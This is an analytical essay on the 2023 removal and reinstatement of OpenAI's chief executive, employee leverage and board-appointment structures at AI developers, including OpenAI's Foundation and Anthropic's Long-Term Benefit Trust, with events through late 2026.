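On 17 November 2023 the four directors removed Altman as chief executive and as a director, and removed Brockman as chair. Altman learned of it on a video call minutes before the public announcement. In its statement, the board said that after a "deliberative review process" it had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors in their work (OpenAI, 2023). The statement contained no examples.

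Most of the directors who had removed Altman left the board when he returned. Taylor and Summers then formed a committee to investigate the removal. They interviewed several law firms, and OpenAI announced in December 2023 that they had chosen WilmerHale. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents, conducted dozens of interviews and finished in March 2024.

According to the summary published by OpenAI, WilmerHale found that the November statement accurately recounted the old board's decision and its reasons. The directors had removed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or what it had told investors and customers. They had expected the removal to ease problems within management and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

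WilmerHale criticised the board for acting on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, and without giving Altman an opportunity to respond to its concerns. Sutskever later agreed that the process was "rushed", and attributed this to the directors' inexperience in board matters. WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

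That last phrase falls well short of an acquittal, though Altman's supporters have treated it as one. A board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts, but hardly any conduct short of a crime would oblige it to do so. The finding that the November statement was accurate established that the directors meant what they wrote, not that Altman had been dishonest.

The published summary has no finding on the startup fund, the ChatGPT launch or the safety approvals. OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) refers to a report that the lawyers had submitted and OpenAI had not published. The New Yorker found in 2026 that no written report had been released, which surprised many employees and executives. Altman recalled that new directors had received oral briefings on the findings, but someone involved disputed this. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt the independence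 of Taylor and Summers, but said he was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. Both men had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, and a finding that he had lied to their predecessors would have reopened the crisis they had come to end. Outsiders cannot tell whether this affected the result without seeing the evidence.

The old board could have commissioned a review like this itself. It would have taken weeks at least, and Altman would almost certainly have heard about it. The directors had to choose between investigating properly and keeping the matter secret, and they chose secrecy. If Sutskever was right about how Altman would react, an open inquiry might have ended with new directors on the board and no majority for any action. But secrecy left them with untested allegations that they could not easily defend in public.

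### Why the board acted

Toner testified that the board removed Altman over a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, and that there was "no one single cause". Many people assumed at the time that the directors thought Altman was moving dangerously fast. Press reports that week linked the removal to Q*, an OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning that had supposedly alarmed some staff. Emmett Shear, who was briefly chief executive after Murati, denied that a specific disagreement over safety was the reason, and WilmerHale ruled out safety and the pace of development as reasons.

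Safety still mattered to the decision, but indirectly. McCauley testified that she had begun to doubt whether the nonprofit board was meaningfully overseeing the business, at a time when the stakes were about to get "a lot higher". A director can believe that every product released so far was safe enough and still conclude that nobody would tell her if the next one was not. Toner's complaint about safety processes is therefore compatible with WilmerHale's finding. She objected to being told that reviews had happened when they had not, whether or not the products were dangerous.

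The evidence for a dispute over commercial strategy is weaker. Reporters wrote in 2023 that Altman was seeking billions of dollars from Middle Eastern funds for a chip venture, that Sutskever and his allies objected to the use of OpenAI's name, and that the company's developer conference that November had deepened the split. Those tensions were probably real, but the parts of Sutskever's memo discussed in his deposition are mostly about how Altman treated colleagues and hardly at all about what OpenAI should sell.

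A personal struggle for power explains more, especially the timing. Altman had reportedly reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for a year and had been waiting for enough board votes to remove him. Altman also had an interest in who sat on the board. That October, Toner published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He and Altman discussed whether Toner should leave the board, and at one point Sutskever supported the idea. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her out. If Altman had replaced her with someone friendlier, there would no longer have been four votes to remove him, which may partly explain why the board hurried.

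OpenAI's lawyer also asked Sutskever about Toner's links to people connected with Anthropic. The only contact he could describe was a very brief discussion of a merger. That discussion took place after the board removed Altman, so it is poor evidence of a motive for removing him.

The best-supported explanation for Altman's removal is the one the board gave, that its members no longer believed what he told them. A power struggle does not explain the independent directors' decision very well. They owned no shares in OpenAI and had no jobs there to protect, and McCauley and Toner both described complaints that went beyond Sutskever's. Sutskever's ambitions and a temporary majority determined when the board acted.

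It is harder to judge whether the directors who removed Altman were right not to believe him. Four former colleagues, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, testified under oath that he had misled or deceived people. Sutskever and Murati now run competing companies, which gives them some reason to think badly of him. But Sutskever also had reasons to be gentle, because when he testified he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. The four accounts are not fully independent, because much of what Sutskever knew came from Murati. The pattern they describe is plausible and several people saw parts of it, but there is no neutral finding on any single episode.

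### What the 2026 verdict decided

*Musk v. Altman* might have produced such findings. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had breached OpenAI's charitable trust and enriched themselves unjustly. But on 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026).

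The jurors had to decide first whether Musk had sued in time, so they never weighed the merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that they did not reach the claim that Microsoft had aided a breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk's own conduct should bar the suit. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Free Press Journal's *The judge & jury never actually ruled on the merits*. The judge thought an appeal would be difficult because the date by which he should have sued is a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer, according to DW.

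Even a full verdict might not have settled what happened in November 2023, because nobody had asked the jury to decide whether Altman misled his board or whether the directors were right to dismiss him. The jury heard testimony about his honesty to help it judge whether to believe him about Musk's claims. That testimony remains useful evidence because the witnesses gave it under oath and lawyers for both sides could question them, but no court has endorsed it.

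### Ways of reaching directors without the chief executive

Much of the trouble in 2023 arose because the directors had no routine way to check what Altman told them. They relied on chance, on Toner's persistence in asking for paperwork, and finally on a secret memo from a colleague who wanted Altman removed. Companies can set up better channels in advance, though each provides only some kinds of information.

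When OpenAI published the WilmerHale summary in March 2024, it also announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. It did not specify who would receive the reports, which matters because a hotline managed by the chief executive's staff is of little use for complaints about the chief executive.

A hotline with an independent recipient might have drawn reports in 2023 from junior employees who knew whether a model had skipped its safety review. The directors could then have compared those reports with Murati's account. The hotline would have helped Murati less, because her evidence consisted largely of private exchanges with Altman, which he would have recognised at once.

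Routine safety reports to directors would have made more difference. In December 2023, a few weeks after the crisis, OpenAI published a safety framework under which an internal advisory group would send its reports to the company's leaders and the board at the same time. Anthropic's October 2024 framework required the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy to send the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their assessment of a model's capabilities, along with internal feedback on it, before deployment. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and elect most of its directors. The Anthropic reports still come from the chief executive, but attaching the testers' comments makes it harder to misdescribe a test.

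If OpenAI's directors had received the joint safety board's decisions directly in 2022, they would have known how many of the GPT-4 additions it had approved, and they would soon have noticed that the number Altman gave them was wrong. They would also have known about GPT-4 Turbo's review. They might have heard about ChatGPT, but only if someone had thought that a chat interface on an existing model needed a review. Safety reports would not have covered the startup fund or Altman's treatment of his executives.

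Directors can also hold regular meetings without executives, as the British governance code recommends. OpenAI's independent directors talked privately among themselves and with Sutskever in the autumn of 2023, but they had no routine for doing so. If they had met senior staff alone every few months, Murati could have raised her complaints earlier and without appearing to join a plot, and the directors could have asked Kwon about the safety review without alarming anyone. They might also have learned that Murati did not want Altman dismissed. Because Sutskever was an executive, he would have attended as a witness and not as a member of the group, which would have been healthy given how much of the case depended on him.

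**Whistleblower law** protects people who use such channels, and California now requires some companies to provide them. SB 53, a California law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, forbids developers to retaliate against employees whose job is to manage serious safety risks if they report certain dangers or breaches of the law. These employees can report to the authorities, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal process and share the reports and their responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person, so a complaint about a chief executive could reach the board without passing through the chief executive.

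The law would not have applied to OpenAI in 2023 even if it had existed. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and outsiders estimate that GPT-4 took about a fifth of that. The duty to run an internal process applies only to covered developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, far more than OpenAI earned in 2022.

The law would now apply to OpenAI, but it would cover only some of the same complaints. An employee must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, meaning roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, or that the company has broken the law itself. Skipping a review the company had promised in its published safety framework could qualify, because large developers must follow their own frameworks.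 Most of Sutskever's memo would not qualify. Telling two researchers different things about who is in charge breaks no safety law, so directors who want to hear about such conduct would have to ask the researchers.

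## Why the removal was reversed within five days

The four directors who removed Altman had the votes they needed, and no court or regulator stopped them. Investors held stakes in OpenAI's commercial company but had no vote on the nonprofit's board. Even so, by 22 November 2023 Altman was chief executive again and three of the four directors had left the board.

### Formal authority and practical power

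*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, the effective control over it. In the paper's model, a superior and a subordinate choose a project. The superior has formal authority, but who has real authority depends on who is informed. If only the subordinate has studied the options, the superior does better to accept the subordinate's proposal than to choose blindly, provided that their interests are similar enough.

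Suppose, with invented numbers, that a board learns enough to judge a proposal for itself 20% of the time, and that the chief executive independently does so 90% of the time. The board makes a real choice in 20% of cases. In another 72% (0.8 × 0.9), only the chief executive knows enough, and the proposal goes through even though the board still has the right to refuse it. In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough to act.

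That describes OpenAI fairly well before autumn 2023, when the directors depended on Altman for most of what they knew, but it does not explain what happened once they stopped deferring to him. In the basic model, a project goes ahead once someone has chosen it, whereas a change of chief executive lasts only if people keep working for the company and funding it. Practical power therefore comes from money, staff and reputation as well as information.

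Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) helps explain the part staff play. People who dislike what an organisation is doing can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave. Their complaints carry more weight when they could go elsewhere, but if leaving is too easy, they may not complain first. The people best placed to change an organisation are often those who would rather stay but have somewhere else to go, and by 20 November nearly everyone at OpenAI was in that position.

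### From 17 to 22 November

The board announced Altman's removal on Friday, 17 November, and made Murati interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and the supplier of its computing, learned of the decision minutes before the public did, according to an analysis by corporate lawyers in LegalTech News. Sutskever defended the removal at a staff meeting and denied that it was a hostile takeover. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed, including Jakub Pachocki, whom Sutskever had presented in his memo as a victim of Altman's dishonesty.

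By Saturday the directors were discussing Altman's return. Several investors were reportedly pressing for it. The New Yorker later reported that Altman planned his comeback from home with lawyers, Airbnb chief executive Brian Chesky and communications consultant Chris Lehane. The directors agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but missed the deadline for doing so.

On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. Murati, whom the board had put in charge two days earlier, was pushing for new directors and intended to rehire both men. The board looked for someone else to run the company. Two technology executives reportedly turned the job down, and Dario Amodei refused to negotiate a deal that might have merged OpenAI with Anthropic. Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch,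 accepted. Dozens of employees announced their resignations in response.

Microsoft then said it would hire Altman to lead a new AI research team, with Brockman, Pachocki and others. On Monday, 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever publicly apologised for his part in the removal. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, only the three independent ones still supported the decision.

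The signatories also wrote that the board had said allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. This is a defensible reading of a nonprofit's purpose, which is to benefit humanity and not to preserve itself, though many people found it outrageous. Microsoft's offer weakened the case for letting the company be destroyed, because if the staff moved there, the same people would build much the same technology at an ordinary company where the nonprofit had no say. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably prefer reduced control over OpenAI to having no control at all.

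The two sides reached a deal on the night of 21 November, and Altman returned the next day. Bret Taylor became chair of an interim board with Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, the only previous director who stayed. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. These terms were a compromise, since he had wanted everyone who voted against him to resign. The old directors could still bargain because nobody else had the right to appoint their successors. Their gains were short-lived, as Altman was back on the board by March 2024.

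### When a dismissal holds

In a hypothetical company with 100 employees, the board has just dismissed a popular chief executive. The numbers here are illustrative. The company can survive if at least 60 employees stay and it keeps at least 70% of its funding. Customers provide 30% of that funding, one large partner 50% and other investors 20%. The dismissal will hold only if the company meets both conditions. Forty-one resignations would overturn it. The large partner could also overturn it alone by withdrawing, even if every employee stayed.

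Each employee has to guess what the others will do. The table gives the value of each choice to a typical employee, in years of salary. Most of what she could lose is her shares, which are worth three years' salary if the company survives and nothing if it collapses.

| Her choice | If the company survives | If the company collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 4 | 0.5 |
| Leave for an ordinary job | 1 | 1 |
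| Leave for an employer that replaces most of her shares | 3 | 3 |

If she thinks the company will survive with probability p, staying is worth 4p + 0.5(1 − p), or 0.5 + 3.5p. When the alternative is an ordinary job, she should stay if p is above about 14%. Once another employer offers to replace her shares, she should stay only if p is above about 71%. If she thinks the odds are even, the offer will change her decision from staying to leaving, whatever she thinks of the chief executive or the board.

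Suppose 20 of the 100 employees would leave with the chief executive in any case, 20 would never leave, and the other 60 think the odds are even. Without the offer, 80 people stay and the company survives, but with it only 20 stay and the company collapses. Each resignation also lowers everyone else's estimate of p, which leads to more resignations.

A joint letter lets employees use the offer to put pressure on the board without accepting it. If the chief executive returns and the shares keep their value, a signatory gets a payoff of 4, and if the board refuses, she can still leave and get 3. She risks little by signing, since no company can dismiss nearly all its staff for doing so.

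OpenAI's employees had a similar choice. A planned share sale led by the investment firm Thrive Capital valued the company at $86 billion and would have let them sell shares they could not otherwise trade. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after his return. Microsoft was both the large partner and the rival employer, so it could affect both funding and staff. *OpenAI’s board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice* (Skeet, 2023), a commentary by an ethics specialist, describes Nadella as hedging his bets. He offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, planned to keep working with OpenAI, and was willing to support Altman's return there, so Microsoft would keep access to the talent and the technology either way.

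Some of the 745 employees who signed the letter might not have left. Nobody tested the threat, and some of them might have disliked working for Microsoft. Some may also have signed without thinking the board was wrong. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. But the directors had to decide within days, and if even half of the signatories had left, OpenAI would have lost almost half its staff.

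### Whether better preparation would have saved the decision

LegalTech News finds fault with almost every practical step the directors took. The directors seem to have expected to publish a short statement and move on. They had no clear communication plan, so fear and rumour spread among staff and investors while Altman and his associates shaped the story on social media. The board announced the removal on a Friday, when companies often release bad news to bury it, but there was little other news in the week before Thanksgiving and OpenAI dominated the coverage. The lawyers in the article could not tell whether the board had consulted any advisers, and judged any consultation cursory at best.

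A fuller explanation might have helped the board, because employees who lose a leader they admire and hear only a vague phrase about candour have little reason to side with directors they hardly know. However, publishing the private complaints and unchecked allegations behind the decision would have exposed the people who complained and given Altman specific claims to dispute.

A successor who agreed with the decision would probably have made more difference. Murati had supplied much of the evidence and was well known to the staff. She could have told them on the first day, as a colleague, that she had seen the conduct the board objected to. But the board appointed her without securing her support, and within two days she was working to bring Altman back.

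Talks with Microsoft before the dismissal could have done the most to make it hold. In the invented company, the large partner would secure half the funding by promising to keep paying, and would remove the generous offer by promising not to hire the staff. But the directors had little to give Microsoft in return, and Nadella could have warned Altman, who had helped to raise $13 billion and build the partnership. Consulting the staff could also have helped the dismissal hold, but it carried an even greater risk that Altman would find out.

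The directors could have improved their timing, without telling anyone, by waiting until after the share sale. Employees would then have had their cash whatever happened to Altman. LegalTech News argues that Altman's power was at its peak because the sale was pending. But waiting was also risky, because the directors would have lost their majority for removal if Altman had replaced Toner with an ally.

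The opposing view is that no preparation could have overcome the investors and employees. Skeet believes the board was right to act and sees its defeat as a victory of profit over ethics. OpenAI's founders designed the board to keep profit out of its decisions, but the employees may have cared more about profit than the directors did. Although LegalTech News criticizes the board's preparation, it also concludes that Altman had the real power, because he had the loyalty of the staff, the support of investors and a wide network in Silicon Valley.

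Money alone cannot explain the reversal, though. Pachocki and the other researchers resigned on the first evening, before Microsoft had offered them anything and before the share sale had taken place. They may have expected Altman to start something new, but they were taking a risk out of loyalty to a person they trusted, which is harder for a board to plan for than a share sale.

The board could probably have avoided the reversal in principle, but not while it needed to keep its plans secret from almost everyone whose support it needed. The directors would have had a reasonable chance if Murati had publicly backed the removal and it had come after the share sale. Good preparation might also have shown them that they would lose. They could then have used their votes to bargain privately for new directors and an investigation, which is roughly what they got anyway after five days of crisis.

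### The employee campaigns of 2026

In 2023 the staff helped a chief executive defeat a board. By 2026 employees at several developers were using similar leverage on the executives themselves, mostly to ask for more caution. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for elite researchers had raised some pay packages to hundreds of millions of dollars. These researchers can easily leave, so executives have to listen to them. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

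The clearest change of course concerned a military contract. In February 2026 the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused a Pentagon contract that lacked explicit limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI agreed to its own deal hours later. Many of its employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and some researchers criticised the deal publicly. Within days Altman told staff that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*. The new terms ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from commercial brokers, such as phone locations, but did not address autonomous weapons. Staff pressure cannot fully explain the change, because customers were also protesting and Anthropic's assistant, Claude,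 had risen to the top of Apple's App Store.

Brockman, now OpenAI's president, backed down over his political donations. He and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections) that supports pro-AI candidates. The group expected another $25 million in early 2026. Employees criticised the gift as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that in June Brockman told employees he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more. A month later, some employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival group. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, credits the staff with the reversal, while the rival group also credited pressure from outside the company. The victory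 was limited, since Brockman was spending his own money and Leading the Future had already received $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

It is harder to say who changed OpenAI's position on regulation, because there are three explanations and all could be true. In September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, committed the company to seeking mandatory national safety rules and supporting state laws in the meantime. Lehane had helped Altman plan his return in 2023 and had since become OpenAI's head of global affairs. Researchers told Curi that they had helped bring about the change. A company spokesperson attributed OpenAI's policies to the rapid progress of its own technology. Other people close to the companies thought that executives had come to expect regulation and wanted to influence it.

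Executives supported some employee campaigns that looked like revolts. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Pachocki, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories believed that no company could realistically slow down alone, and an executive who shares that belief has good reason to welcome such a petition.

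Anthropic's leaders also faced criticism from their own researchers. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic endorsed his concerns. A few days later, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026). The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one, since Amodei had been arguing about caution with colleagues since his years at OpenAI.

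Google's staff had less success in 2026, when they opposed a deal that let the military use Google's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". About 600 employees, and later about 1,000, signed a letter against it, but Google kept the contract and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. In 2018 thousands of employees had signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let that contract lapse. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gives several reasons for the difference. Layoffs had made employees less secure, and Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, so an engineer who left Google in protest had few large employers to choose from that had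 not done so.

Staff at DeepMind's British offices then sought a more permanent voice. They voted to join two unions, with 98% of ballots in favour, and asked management to recognise the unions, according to The Next Web. Recognition would require managers to negotiate with the unions on some matters but would not give employees a veto over military contracts.

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reported that the company defended the dismissals as a response to a breach of trust. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reported that the three believe OpenAI punished them for speaking openly about safety.

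Korbak, Wang and Balesni took their case to the people who oversee the executives. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies, they denied leaking to the press and argued that they had followed the working norms of the time. They warned that former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or consult outside experts. This matters to the committee's members whether or not the dismissals were justified, because they depend on safety staff to learn what executives leave out. Employees who are unsure what they may share will probably share less with directors too.

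## Who appoints and removes the directors

The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 appealed to the people who oversee the company's executives. Such an appeal is worth making only if the overseers are free to disagree with the executives, which depends largely on who appointed them and who can remove them.

An appointer cannot order directors to vote a certain way, because directors owe their duties to the company and its purpose. But the appointer can pick people who already share its goals and replace those who turn out not to, so after a few years the board usually wants roughly what the appointer wants. Both sides understood this at OpenAI in November 2023, when much of the bargaining over Altman's return was about who would sit on the next board.

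A trust's influence over a board also depends on how many seats it fills. Suppose, as an invented example, that each director it picks will support it in a dispute four times out of five, independently of the others. If the trust fills four of seven seats and the other three directors always oppose it, it needs the votes of all four of its directors, which it will get about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If it fills all seven seats, it needs any four votes, which it will get about 97% of the time. A majority of one can therefore be fragile even when each director usually supports the trust. A right to remove directors helps, because the trust can replace a director who voted against it and try again, though it may be too late by then.

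### Owners who can replace the board

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, owns far less than half of the company but holds a majority of the votes, through shares that carry ten votes each. If Meta's directors dismissed him for insisting on releasing a model they thought too dangerous, the dismissal would be valid, but he could then vote to remove them and elect others, who could reappoint him. Directors who foresee this have little reason to dismiss him. They can argue with him, record their objections in the minutes or resign.

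Elon Musk has similar control of SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company, xAI, in 2026. OpenAI's other founders refused him that kind of control before he left its board in February 2018. AI is now one division of SpaceX, so whoever runs it answers to Musk, and the only board overseeing it is SpaceX's, whose members he can replace.

Google DeepMind has a parent company rather than a controlling founder. Its chief executive reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who answers to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held just over half of its votes between them. Nobody at DeepMind chooses anyone higher up this chain. If DeepMind's leaders refused to release a model, they would be employees in a dispute with their employer, and Google could replace them without changing any directors.

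An owner who controls a company can easily keep its board and chief executive in agreement, and an owner who cares about safety can ignore investors who want a faster launch. But nobody can overrule an owner who is mistaken or who stops caring about safety.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has the authority to appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The company's many investors do not elect its directors. If the directors refused to dismiss a chief executive whom the Foundation no longer trusted, the Foundation could replace them with people who would.

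The Foundation also owned 26% of the commercial company when OpenAI restructured, and Stokel-Walker gave the same figure in November 2026. Its control comes from a separate right to appoint directors rather than from this stake. Under ordinary majority voting, a 26% holder could not elect any director against the wishes of the other shareholders. OpenAI can therefore sell new shares and reduce the Foundation's percentage without giving the buyers a say over the board.

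However, the stake gives the Foundation a financial reason to be lenient with the commercial company. If a delayed launch cut the company's value by $100 billion, the Foundation would lose $26 billion on paper, leaving less for its charitable work. Its directors must put the mission first, but they could sincerely believe that a richer Foundation serves the mission better. A nonprofit with no shares would have less reason to be lenient, but it would also have less money to spend on its mission.

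Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Suppose the Foundation has eight directors, six of whom make up the whole commercial board, and those six unanimously approve a risky launch. The Foundation could reverse the decision by replacing them, but that would take five votes, and only two of its directors had no part in the approval. At least three of the six would have to vote to remove their own board over a decision they had just supported.

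Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thought the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants, with little control over the business. OpenAI's outside directors knew too little about the company in 2023, so overlap also has a benefit. A Foundation director who also sits on the commercial board will at least see its papers and attend its meetings.

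OpenAI has tried to get some of this benefit without the conflict. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Delaware's attorney general recorded this arrangement when she completed her review of the restructuring. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, to its board. He attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer, so he can hear what executives tell its directors without later having to defend votes he cast there. Kolter and Christiano can warn the Foundation's other directors but are too few to outvote them.

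The attorneys general matter because the Foundation has no shareholders to complain if it fails to use its powers. California's memorandum requires the Foundation to keep control of the commercial board, so OpenAI would violate the memorandum if it gave that control to investors. This condition protects the Foundation's right to choose directors, but it cannot ensure that the Foundation chooses people who will challenge the executives. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether it had done so because, as Aprill pointed out, companies like OpenAI have to publish very little about their governance.

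The Foundation's directors fill vacancies on their own board, as OpenAI's nonprofit directors did before the restructuring. A board that picks its own successors can preserve a mission for decades, but it can also move far from that mission before anyone outside has the right to correct it.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides the power to appoint directors between two groups. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed its initial public offering, selling 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each. The buyers received very little control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three days before the closing, describes the company's five classes of common stock as part of a "novel capital and corporate governance structure".

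| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | Yes | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors |
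| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | A few limited matters |

A public benefit corporation's directors may weigh its mission against profit, but shareholders normally elect them and could choose directors who give the mission less weight. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, therefore added a trust in 2023. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Class T stock was to let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. In February 2026 the trustees gained the right to elect four of the seven directors, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), a newsletter article based on the final prospectus.

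The trust has five positions for trustees, one of which was vacant at the time of the final prospectus. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. The other members are Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in October in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely.

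Like the OpenAI Foundation's board, the trust picks its own members. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, who might therefore be people who care about the mission or people who are comfortable with the founders. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the design was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they would lose no money from a delayed launch, whereas the OpenAI Foundation could lose a great deal.

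*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, calls the trust opaque and describes it as able to stop company decisions. The trustees can do this only indirectly, by choosing directors who will stop them. They can also give advice, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. Under the charter in force before the IPO, Anthropic also had to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, presumably to give the trustees time to speak to the directors they chose.

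Anthropic's seven founders hold **the founders' share**, a single Class F share, through a jointly owned company. The share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, however much Class A stock Anthropic later sells. If every public shareholder voted against the founders' candidate for one of the three remaining seats, the candidate would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Anthropic began preparing the share in August 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported at the time that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before and that the aim was to insulate them from outside shareholders.

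Amazon and Google have no say in that election, although they owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's stock after the offering, according to Zinner. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also names the New York Times as a model, where a family trust elects most of the board through a special class of stock. The combination at Anthropic is unusual because the founders and the trust are separate. Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace Meta's whole board, but the Class F share gives no power over the trust's four seats at Anthropic.

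The seven founders control the Class F share by majority, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, needs the support of three of the other six. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. For example, if the public shareholders divided 70–30 over a candidate, the founders' votes would divide 70–30 too. A serious disagreement among the founders would therefore leave the public shareholders to decide the three seats.

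The IPO also changed who elects one of those seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis on the forum LessWrong, lists the board just before the IPO. Common shareholders had elected Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board. Investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Shareholders now fill all three seats in the general vote, so Razavi needs the founders' support to keep hers.

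When Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in April 2026, the trust's appointees outnumbered the other directors by four to three. The trust's other appointees were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Jay Kreps. Kreps resigned in May, and the trust had still not filled his seat in late October. For most of 2026, the trust therefore lacked the board majority it had the right to appoint.

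### Changing or overruling the trust

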